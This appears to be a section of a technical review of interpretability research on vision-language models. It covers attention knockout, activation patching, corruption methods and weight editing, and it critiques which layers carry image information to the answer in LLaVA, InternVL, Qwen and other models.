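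The refusals therefore suggest a change in behaviour, as the model appears to describe an image only when the prompt positions carry some sign of one. The F1 of 0.4 is a better guide to how much detail those positions carry, because the model was still writing descriptions.

### Scoring answers that the model cannot refuse

A researcher can avoid the problem of refusals by supplying the answers and measuring the probability the model assigns to each. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each model received 16 frames from a video and two Italian descriptions, only one of them correct. For example, a little girl walks on a carpet in one description and on a path in the other. The researchers inserted each description as the model's answer, summed the log-probabilities of its tokens, and counted the model as correct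 if the true description scored higher.

They used 100 videos and 1,600 pairs of descriptions for each of three kinds of content: spatial, causal and temporal. Then they blocked different parts of the prompt from the video in all layers at once. The table shows how many decisions changed and how accuracy shifted on the spatial and causal pairs.

| Part blocked from the video | Decisions that changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
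|---|---|---|
| The instruction, "Choose the correct description" | 5–8% | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| First option | 15–25% | −8.8 to −5.0 |
| Second option | 11–18% | −8.5 to −2.6 |
| Instruction and both options | 20–26% | −15.5 to −10.6 |
| The answer | 3–8% | −1.4 to +0.3 |

The block on the instruction and both options resembles the one that made InternVL2-76B refuse, because it stops the text before the answer from attending to the visual input but lets the answer attend to it. On the spatial pairs, Qwen2.5-VL scored 67% with the video and 54% without it, and the block removed 11.75 of those 13 points, or about 90%. In the other spatial and causal tests, it removed a little over 80% of the video's contribution. A refusal can't explain these losses, so blocking the text before the answer can remove most of the benefit of the visual input. We can't infer from this how much InternVL2-76B lost, since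 the models and the task are different.

An unfamiliar internal state might still have affected the scores. This is less likely because blocking the instruction had little effect, although the instruction is also shorter than the options. In this task, the instruction is the same for every video, and the options contain the details that the model has to check. A request such as "describe the image" has no options, so only the instruction in the user's text can hold a summary of the picture. The words that take up image information therefore depend on how the user phrases the request.

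Within the answer options, blocking nouns from attending to the video usually did the most damage. In LLaVA-OneVision, the words that distinguished the true description from the false one were often the most affected. Verbs mattered more for the temporal pairs, where the answer depends on the order of events. Tests with English translations of 200 pairs of each kind showed broadly the same pattern, although verbs had less effect.

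The temporal results are hard to interpret because both models scored below chance (43% and 44%) even with the full video. They scored 77% and 73% when they only had to answer A or B. Scoring whole sentences seems to favour certain wordings regardless of the video. For pairs whose key word was "while", the largest group, the two models gave the higher score to the true description only 13% and 17% of the time.

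Testa and colleagues also applied the logit lens after each layer. For spatial and causal pairs, both models clearly preferred the true description only from about layer 22 of 28 onward, and blocking the options had its strongest effect in these late layers. They contrast this with the early and middle layers that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues identified. However, the block was active in every layer, so the late effect shows when a difference between the two descriptions becomes readable. The options could have received the image information that caused this difference much earlier, so the results of the two studies are compatible.

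### Measuring information in the question

Instead of looking only at the answer, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much the hidden states reveal about it. They used the same six types of GQA question with LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of the visual tokens (V) and of the question positions (L), compressed both averages, and estimated how well the two predict the score that the model gives to the correct answer (Y). They then split this predictive information into four parts:

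I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is the information both averages provide, U_V is what only the visual tokens provide, U_L is what only the question positions provide, and S is what only the two together provide. In both models, U_V was highest in the first layers and then declined, while U_L rose steeply from about layer 19 of 32. At the end of LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_L made up about 82% of the total and U_V about 6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language in layers 0 to 10, consolidates it in layers 10 to 20 and determines its answer after that.

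These curves are correlational, so the researchers also blocked the question's access to the image in LLaVA-1.6-7B. For the relation questions, U_V rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits and U_L rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. They interpret the rise in U_V as visual information that could not leave the visual tokens, and the rise in U_L as the model compensating for the lost connection.

Neither interpretation fits the architecture well. The visual tokens come before the question, so the causal mask keeps their hidden states identical with and without the block, and they can't retain more information because of it. The increase in U_V must come from a change in the answer scores or from the estimation procedure. The increase in U_L is a bigger problem, because the question positions scored higher on the quantity that is supposed to reflect translated visual evidence even though they were cut off from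 the image in every layer. A high U_L is therefore weak evidence that image information has reached the question positions.

The abstract gives S as less than 2% of the total, but the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B average 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%. Wu and colleagues advise caution with the absolute values and note that blocking all 32 layers can't test the three stages separately. They don't report how the block affected accuracy. The study is useful for comparing overall trends in two similar models, but it adds little evidence about which layers transfer image information to the question.

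### Later transfer in newer models

The clearest evidence that the layers differ between models comes from studies that ran the same test on more than one model. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with InternVL3.5-8B. They asked each model either to list the objects in a photograph or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. To exclude objects that a model could guess from the background, they used an image-editing model to erase each object from its photograph. They kept only the 2,248 objects that every model recognised in the original and did not report in the edited version.

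They then blocked every position after the image from attending to the patches on the object, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the early to middle layers did the most damage, and blocking later layers changed little. In InternVL3.5-8B, blocking the middle to later layers did the most damage. The two tasks relied on some of the same early layers, but drawing a box also relied on layers after those. The block covered the question, the last position and the generated answer together, so it shows which layers the model uses to read the object patches but not which text positions receive the information.

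A second method gave a similar result. The researchers took 50 photographs and made a copy of each with the object edited out. They ran the model on both versions and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the original run into the edited run. They scored each head by how much this reduced the difference between the two runs. The most influential heads were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5-8B. Only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL ranked in the top ten for both naming objects and drawing boxes around them. Switching off the heads that mattered most for naming still made the boxes worse, which suggests that the model identifies an object before it works out the object's extent.

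This study also bears on the first drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the patches on the object (8% of the visual tokens) with an average vector reduced naming accuracy from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing a random 48% of the tokens reduced it only to 54.8%. If the question tokens draw on a general impression of the picture in the first layers, about half the patches must be enough to supply it, at least for naming objects. Otherwise, part of the first drop has another cause, such as the extra attention that shifts to the text when many visual tokens are blocked.

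*Just MLPs* (2026) compares layer groups most directly. It blocks text from attending to the image in the first, middle or last ten layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and tests both models on two benchmarks, RWQA and MMStar. The scores are percentages.

| Layers blocked | Qwen3-VL-4B, RWQA | Qwen3-VL-4B, MMStar | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RWQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 64.9 | 54.9 | 37.0 |
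| First ten | 72.9 | 62.8 | 49.4 | 31.0 |
| Middle ten | 45.9 | 40.5 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Last ten | 71.1 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 36.4 |
| All | 46.1 | 25.6 | 42.4 | 24.9 |

Blocking access to the image in the first ten layers did not lower Qwen3-VL-4B's score on RWQA, while blocking it in the middle ten lowered the score as much as blocking it in all 36. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about six points on each benchmark when the first ten layers were blocked. Blocking the middle ten lowered its score on RWQA but hardly changed it on MMStar.

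The researchers then compared the attention output with and without the block, found the directions in which it differed most, and restored only those. With the block on all layers, restoring 32 directions brought Qwen3-VL-4B's score on RWQA from 46.1% back to 68.4%. Most of the image information this benchmark requires therefore passes to the text in a small number of directions, even though each hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

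A model may process the image in its early layers even if the text tokens don't use the image there. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* found that blocking text from the image in layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision did no harm, but making the visual tokens skip those layers lowered performance a lot. The visual tokens were evidently exchanging or transforming information among themselves before it was passed to the text. In LLaVA, by contrast, this processing took place in the same layers as the transfer to the text. Blocking text from the image can't detect this processing, so a layer where the block has no effect may still be needed to process the image.

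### Comparing the results by depth

The models have between 28 and 80 layers, so the same layer number can fall at very different depths. The table gives relative depth as the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Study | Model | What the researchers blocked | Layers that mattered most | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 40 layers | Question from image, nine layers at a time | 0–8 and 6–14 | 0–20% and 15–35% |
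| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B, 80 layers | Prompt and generated words from image, from one layer onward | 20–40 | 25–50% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | The same | 4–20 | 13–63% |
| *Just MLPs* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | Text from image, ten layers at a time | 0–9 and, on RWQA, 11–20 | 0–28% and 34–63% |
| *Just MLPs* | Qwen3-VL-4B, 36 layers | The same | 13–22 | 36–61% |
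| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | All later positions from object patches, four layers at a time | Early to middle; main heads in 11–16 | 34–50% for the heads |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B, 36 layers | The same | Middle to late; main heads in 16–22 | 44–61% for the heads |
| *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* | LLaVA-OneVision | Text from image | Middle; no effect in 6–12 | Middle |
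| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B, 32 layers | Question from image, all layers at once | Not measurable | – |
| Testa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 28 layers each | Parts of the prompt from video, all layers at once | Not measurable | – |

"Early to middle layers" fairly describes where image information enters the question in the LLaVA-1.5 models. It also roughly fits InternVL2-76B, although the first quarter of that model contributes little. "Middle layers" is more accurate for Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision. Someone who blocked only the first third of the layers in these three models could wrongly conclude that no image information enters the question.

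Much of this difference must come from the models themselves, because two of the studies found it with the same tasks and the same blocks. Nobody has isolated the cause. The newer models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their image encoders, language models and training, and no study in the table varied only one of these.

The task changes the size of the effect more consistently than it changes the layers where the effect occurs. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, all six types of GQA question showed drops in the same layers, but the second drop was barely present for comparison and logic questions. The task can also extend the range of layers, which is wider for drawing a box than for naming an object.

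The number of layers blocked at once matters in the newer studies too. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked single layers, the models' ability to name objects hardly changed, but blocking groups of four or six layers had an effect. Even ten layers may be too few. On MMStar, separately blocking the first, middle and last ten layers of Qwen3-VL-4B changed its score by −2.1, −24.4 and +0.3 points, a total loss of about 26 points. Blocking every layer lowered the score by 39 points. Either the six layers outside these groups account for the difference, or some layers can compensate for others when only one group is blocked.

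The same problem appears in models that also process sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that MiniCPM-o2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 process audio and visual information mainly in their deeper layers. One result for MiniCPM-o2.6 did not fit this pattern, and the researchers suggest that the transfer extends over more layers than their nine-layer window covered.

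## Copying activations between runs to find what restores an answer

Activation patching tests whether particular vectors inside a model carry enough information to change its answer. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies some vectors from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. For the door question, the second input could be the same photograph with a metal door. If copying the hidden state at "door" from the wooden-door run into the metal-door run makes the model answer "Wood", that hidden state was enough to decide the answer. A knockout can't show this because it only removes connections.

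### Three runs and two scores

The basic procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the original input. The researcher saves its internal vectors and records P_clean, the probability of the original answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets a changed input. The researcher records P_corrupted, the probability of the same answer.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the changed input again, but the researcher overwrites the chosen vectors with the saved ones. The model computes everything after that point as usual, which gives P_patched.

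The indirect effect is the amount by which the patch raises the probability:

indirect effect = P_patched − P_corrupted

The normalised restoration score divides this by the amount the corruption took away:

R = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Wood" is 0.80 with the wooden door, 0.10 with the metal door and 0.45 after the patch. The indirect effect is 0.35 and R is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost probability. R would be 1.1 if the patch raised the probability to 0.87, and −0.1 if the patch lowered it to 0.03.

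R can be misleading when the corruption barely changes the answer's probability. If the corruption lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.75, a patch that raises it to 0.78 has an R of 0.6 but an indirect effect of just three percentage points. It is therefore best to report both R and the indirect effect.

Some patches must give exactly 1, which makes them useful tests of the code. One copies the hidden states at every position after any one layer, so the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run. Another copies the last position's hidden state after the final layer, because the model predicts its first word from that vector alone.

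### Probability or logit difference

The scores that the output matrix gives to words are called logits. Many studies measure the difference between two of them, here the logit of "Wood" minus the logit of "Metal". The two main guides to the method, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), both recommend this measure over probability. Each part of the model adds a vector to the hidden state, so the parts' contributions to the logits roughly add up too, but their effects on probability don't. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Wood" from 0.50 to 0.88, but if the probability starts at 0.99, it rises by less than one percentage point.

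Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can also miss parts of a model that work against that answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the right answer had an average probability of 0.03 after corruption, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Using probability, they found only one of the two attention heads known to hurt performance on the task, but they found both using the logit difference.

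Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can make a patch that simply damages the model look like a restoration. Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, where "Metal" is far ahead. If a patch scrambles the hidden state so that both words have equal logits, the difference becomes 0. R is then 4 / 8 = 0.5, although the patch has restored no information about wood. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the problem.

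### The direction of the copy

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising", and it tests whether the clean activations are necessary to keep the answer. They call copying from clean to corrupted "denoising", which tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the answer.

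Denoising and noising can give different results for the same model. Suppose the hidden states at "door" and "wood" both carry the door's material, and the model needs only one of them. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone doesn't change it, because the other still supplies the information. A researcher who tried only noising would conclude that neither mattered.

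Suppose the model needs two vectors, one for which object the question is about and one for that object's material, and the corruption changes both. Denoising either vector alone doesn't restore the answer, since the other is still wrong, but noising either one breaks it.

A finding that a component is necessary holds only for the inputs and patches the study tried. In text models, some attention heads become active only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so noising a head can make it look much less important than it normally is.

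For similar reasons, the effects of separate patches rarely sum to the effect of applying them together. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restored groups of attention and feed-forward outputs in five models. On average, the effect of restoring a whole group was 32% as large as the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, but part of the gap arises because the sum counts helpful and harmful effects alike, whereas they offset each other in the joint patch.

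### What to copy

A researcher also has to decide how much to copy at once. The hidden state at a position contains everything that earlier layers have added there. If copying it after layer 15 restores the answer, the information had arrived by layer 15, but any layer up to that point may have added it. Copying only the attention output or the feed-forward output of layer 15, the terms a and f in the layer's update, tests what that layer added. Copying the output of a single attention head narrows the test to that head.

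In activation patching, the copied vector can affect every later layer. In path patching, the researcher lets it affect only one chosen later component. This can show, for example, whether a head influences the answer directly or only through another head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole hidden states and then narrowing down.

With images, patching a single position is often not enough. If information about the door is spread over 40 visual tokens, copying one of them leaves 39 that still show metal. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of pictures that contradict what a model expects, reports that patching only the last position did not work, but patching all positions changed most answers.

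Copying activations from several neighbouring layers together makes effects larger, much as widening the window does in a knockout. Zhang and Nanda found that jointly patching 3, 5 or 10 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and interpreting the result of a joint patch as an effect of the whole window.

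Fine-grained patching takes a lot of computation. Testing 28 layers, 20 positions, both directions and four patch strengths requires 4,480 patched runs for one pair of inputs. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that each LLaVA experiment in their image-pair study took 90 hours or more on one graphics card.

### Ways to corrupt the input

Patching can only show how the model handles what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of corruption determines what the experiment tests. If both photographs show a door in a bedroom, for example, patching will not find the parts of the model that recognise a door or a bedroom.

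| Corruption | Example for the door question | What a successful patch shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers added to all 576 visual tokens | The copied vectors help the model recover from the noise | The model has never seen such input |
| Replaced words | "The door" becomes "the table", which is metal | The copied vectors depend on the changed words | The image itself stays the same |
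| Blank image | A black picture | The copied vectors carry something useful from the photograph | Everything in the picture changes at once |
| Matched image | The same room with a metal door | The copied vectors carry the difference between wood and metal | Good pairs are hard to make |

Noise is the easiest to apply, since it needs no second photograph. Its main problem is that it can disrupt the model's normal workings as well as remove information. Zhang and Nanda showed this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Certain heads normally copy the right name and give it 58% of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" made these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 26% to 21%. Replacing it with "Mary" instead made "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to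 "John" as usual.

This also affected the patching results. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steer the copying heads brought back the full logit difference after word replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). On factual questions, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did, though on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peaks. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are false, but they recommend word replacement whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

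Experiments on text usually add noise to the few tokens of a name. A picture has hundreds of visual tokens, so restoring the vector at one position leaves hundreds of noisy ones that later layers can still attend to. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture. No patch restored the answer, even when they patched ten layers at a time.

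Noise did work for Liu and colleagues, who added enough of it to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance and still found components that restored the answer. In Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the strongest was a cross-attention layer. They used yes-or-no questions and logit differences, whereas Basu and colleagues measured the probability of answers such as "Seattle" and patched one position at a time. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

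The amount of noise also matters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a text model can still give the right answer at a noise level just below the usual one. Palit and colleagues found that more noise did not steadily lower BLIP's performance, and they could not explain why.

A blank image avoids random numbers, but it removes the room, light and furniture as well as the door. A patch might then help by restoring the information that the picture shows a room, which makes "Wood" a better guess. A matched image keeps the room, light and furniture the same and provides a specific wrong answer, "Metal", for the logit difference.

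One way to make such pairs is to flip photographs horizontally, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* does for questions about left and right. Flipping changes the answer and leaves the difficulty almost the same. The paper uses the pairs to compare the two routes to the answer, and keeps only those where the model answers correctly for both images. Another way is to change one object with an image-editing model, but these models often alter other pixels too. In one set of 60 edited pairs, only 14 were identical outside the intended region.

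A study can also keep the image fixed and change only the instruction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does this by telling a model to answer either from the picture or from general knowledge. Both runs contain the same image information, so the patches trace which source the model follows.

### Early layers in LLaVA

Basu and colleagues used word replacement to study questions that need both a picture and outside knowledge. One example pairs a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" To answer "Seattle", the model has to recognise the building and recall where it is. The researchers call "this building" a visual constraint, meaning a phrase that refers to something in the picture and that the answer has to fit. "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006" also has a textual constraint, the year.

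They collected 9.7K questions with one visual constraint, and 650 more with both kinds. The questions came from OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, and from two text-only sets on films and on well-known facts, for which they found matching pictures online. GPT-4 marked most of the constraints, and the researchers checked them. (The sizes they list for the three parts add up to about 7,700, so the total is uncertain.)

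For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" and makes the picture unnecessary. They then restored attention or feed-forward outputs from the clean run. In LLaVA-7B, the largest effects came from feed-forward layers 1 to 4 at the words of the visual constraint, compared with layers 4 to 7 in its text-only counterpart. Restoring a single layer was enough to show an effect in LLaVA, while in the text model they had to restore windows of five layers. The effects also came from early layers in a multimodal version of Phi-2, a small language model. For textual constraints such as the year, both early and middle layers mattered, and the researchers had to restore at least six layers at once.

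Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text models do. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because every run uses the same picture and, because of the causal mask, has the same hidden states at the visual tokens. The runs differ only in whether the prompt contains "this building" or "Taj Mahal", so their hidden states first differ at those words. An early effect there may come from the model processing the new words, with little image information involved. The comparison with the text model has a similar problem, since that model receives the building's name and LLaVA receives only "this building".

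Other results also suggest a later stage. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who changed the image instead of the words, found that the heads that mattered most in LLaVA-1.5-7B were in layers 11 to 16. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to extract information from a model's internal vectors. In three LLaVA-style models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only between the middle and late ones. If the model has not yet identified the building by layer 4, the first four layers can't look up its city. One could test this directly by keeping the question fixed and replacing the Space Needle in the image with another building.

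Basu and colleagues also proposed that a small group of visual tokens passes on the image information. They calculated how much each visual token adds to the last word of the constraint through attention. In the first layer, the largest contributions came from tokens 540 to 576, which they suggest may summarise the image. These tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture and are the closest to the question, so their position could explain their large contributions. The researchers did not block or patch these tokens, so their effect on the answer is unknown.

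The same calculation showed that attention in layers 16 and 17 carries most of the information from the constraint to the last position. This attention contributed more when the answer was correct, but its contribution predicted correctness less well than the model's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction).

### Editing the layers that a trace points to

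Basu and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by changing weights in the early feed-forward layers. Their method, MultEdit, treats a layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the vector that enters the matrix at the last word of the visual constraint. The researchers first search for an output z that makes the correct answer likely, then choose new weights W* that minimise

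‖W*k − z‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the key produce the desired output, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. The solution can be written as

W* = W + (z − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

If λ is small compared with ‖k‖², W*k is almost exactly z. An input at right angles to k gives the same output as before the edit, so many other answers can stay the same.

On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, MultEdit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82. The probability was 0.76 when the researchers reworded the question, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For facts about rare landmarks, the probability was 0.83 after editing and 0.79 with reworded questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. MultEdit did better than the fine-tuning methods the researchers compared it with.

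The edit works, but this doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. The method searches for whatever output produces the right answer, so it could succeed in a layer that normally plays no part in producing that answer. Basu and colleagues found that edits to middle and late layers also worked, though less well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already tested this assumption in GPT-J, a text model. For 652 facts, they compared how strongly a layer could restore the fact with how well an edit to that layer replaced it. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer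 tested except the last.

They then changed the editing task to resemble the trace more closely, with a noisy input and the true fact as the target. Tracing and editing results now agreed to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success much better. A trace can therefore suggest where to try an edit, but finding the best layer requires comparing edits at different layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains this mismatch by noting that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, which may be far from the weights that produced it.

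### Image pairs and attention heads

Golovanevsky and colleagues built their method, NOTICE, on pairs of matched images. They took the pairs from three existing collections. One varies the subject, verb or object of a scene, another varies the state of an object (such as a modern or an ancient building), and the third varies the expression on a face. Each question offered two options, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

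Most of these pairs are separate photographs, so the background can change along with the puppy or goat. The researchers argue that this matters little because image encoders recognise objects in many settings. To check, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to change one element of a photograph. In BLIP, these edited pairs gave much the same pattern across layers as the separate photographs, which suggests that the backgrounds did not cause it.

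Their case against noise is less complete. They consider it unreliable partly because it did not highlight the middle layers, which studies of text models had found important. But one purpose of the experiment was to find out whether those layers matter for images. Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts attention heads is a stronger argument.

The researchers then patched individual heads to look for "universal" ones. A head counted as universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average on every task, whether they had corrupted the image or the text. BLIP had three universal or nearly universal heads. The layer 3 head attended to the part of the picture that matched a word, such as the mouth for an emotion. The layer 5 head attended away from the object on two of the three tasks, and the layer 0 head reduced attention to background patches that other heads weighted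 heavily. LLaVA-1.5-7B had seven such heads by the main count and six according to an appendix. All of them spread attention away from heavily weighted patches, and none picked out the object.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention in BLIP links words to objects and that self-attention in LLaVA does not. The claim about LLaVA goes further than the evidence. Patching LLaVA's heads at the correct answer word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while patching them at the "Assistant:" marker changed it by up to 0.4. The marker comes right before the answer, so heads there can affect the output directly, while information written at the answer word still has to reach the marker. The study could easily have missed heads that bring object information into other question positions. The descriptions of what the heads do also come from attention maps, which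 are a poor guide to what a head passes on.

On the subject-verb-object pairs, BLIP gave exactly the right answer to 16.1% of questions and LLaVA to 40.9%. The BLIP experiments used only correctly answered questions, so their results on this task cover only a small minority of cases.

### Tracing an object through the layers

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, again used noise, but added it to the picture itself, before the image encoder. They used 500 COCO photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether each contained an object that was in fact present. They restored one kind of vector at a time, in one layer, for one of seven groups of positions: visual tokens before, on and after the object, early and late words of the prompt, the word for the object, and the last position. Restoring a whole group avoids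 some of the difficulty of restoring a single visual token among hundreds.

The attention outputs at the last position in the middle layers restored more than any other attention outputs. The last position's attention to the object, both in the picture and in the question, also rose sharply around layer 15. The feed-forward outputs mattered first at the object's visual tokens, then at the word for the object in the middle layers, and finally at the last position. This order fits the text-mediated route but doesn't rule out the direct one, because the last position could take information from both the word and the picture.

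However, every object asked about was in the picture, so the right answer was always "Yes", and the score was the probability of "Yes". A patch that made the model more likely to say "Yes" to any question would therefore look like restored perception. Adding questions about absent objects would distinguish the two effects.

Li and colleagues used the trace to build a repair that needs no training. They take attention and feed-forward outputs at the last position from the layers with the highest restoration scores, multiply each by its score, add them to the outputs of later layers, and rescale the result to its original length. They tested this on POPE, which asks whether objects are in a picture. The version they used includes absent objects that are likely to appear in such a scene. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. A general bias towards "Yes" can't explain the gain, because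 the test includes questions whose right answer is "No".

The repair depended heavily on the choice of layers and much less on the exact tracing scores, as in GPT-J. Using only the first ten layers gave 78.5% accuracy, slightly worse than no repair, and using only the last ten gave 80.4%. Without the restoration scores as weights, accuracy was still 84.4%.

### Image information or a finished answer

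A patch that restores the answer may have copied either image information or an answer the model had already worked out. The difference matters most at the last position, where copying the activation after the final layer restores the answer "Wood" whatever route the information took.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) shows this shift in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the 60 edited image pairs mentioned above, the edit changes whether an action is safe. One pair shows two versions of a street scene, with the question "Can I cross the light now?" The models classified each combination of image and question as safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept only the pairs that a model classified correctly. They then copied vectors in both directions, at the edited region, at a key word in the question, or at the last position.

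In all three models, copying the visual tokens of the edited region changed the verdict in earlier layers, and copying the last position changed it in later ones. Some shift like this is unavoidable, because the difference between the two inputs starts in the visual tokens and has to end up at the last position. The useful result is the depth of the shift, which marks where copying the visual tokens is no longer enough to change the answer.

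A second test examined what the late vectors contain. For each pair, the researchers averaged the difference between safe and unsafe hidden states at the last position over all the other pairs, and added that average to the run. Adding it in late layers changed the verdict much as the pair's own hidden state did. An average taken from other pictures can't contain the details of this one, so it supplied a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". A simple classifier trained on the last position also predicted the model's verdict better than it predicted the correct label, including when the model was wrong.

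The same order appears without any images. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched four text models that had to predict the output of short programs. Patching mattered at the changed words or code in early layers, at a few intermediate positions in middle layers, and at the last position in late layers. A strong late effect at the last position is therefore poor evidence about how a model uses a picture. Patches at the visual tokens or question positions are more informative, if only the image differs between the two runs. Even if the effect at one position is weak, several positions may carry the information together, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues caution.

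## Deciding which route the model normally uses

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5 reached different conclusions about how image information reaches the answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that it goes through the question positions, because blocking the last position from attending to the image had little effect. Neo and colleagues concluded that the last position gets object information directly from the visual tokens. Both studies relied on attention knockout. A model with two working routes can lose one and still answer correctly, so a small effect doesn't show that the blocked route is normally unused.

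### The evidence for direct reading

Neo and colleagues began by replacing the vectors on and next to an object with an average vector, as described in the first section. For comparison, they replaced 40 random vectors, and then the 40 that a gradient-based method rated most important. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong.

| Vectors replaced | Describing the image | "Is there a dog in this image?" | "What is on the bed?" |
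|---|---|---|---|
| 33 on and next to the object | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| 40 with the highest gradient scores | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Even replacing 250 random vectors spoiled at most 24% of the answers. The percentages for the first two tasks seem to be based on about 40 images, so they are less precise than the collection of 4,318 photographs suggests. However, the contrast was even stronger in a second model, LLaVA-Phi.

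Both routes begin at the object's visual tokens, so this experiment can't show which one the model uses. Neo and colleagues therefore ran knockouts on 100 questions like the one about the bed. They started the model's answer with "It is a", which put "a" at the last position, and blocked that position from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours. A score of 1.00 means the block did no harm.

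Blocking layers 15 to 24 lowered the score to 0.82, and blocking every layer lowered it to 0.67. Blocking only the first ten layers had no effect. Blocking the other patches had the most effect in those early layers, where it lowered the score to 0.88. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model processes the context in the early layers and extracts information about the object in the middle to late layers.

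A score of 0.67 also means that two thirds of the performance survived when the last position could never attend to the object. Information about the object may still have reached it through the question or from background patches. The experiment supports direct reading, but it also suggests that the model has another way to get the answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used a larger LLaVA model and different questions, so the two sets of measurements conflict less than the conclusions do.

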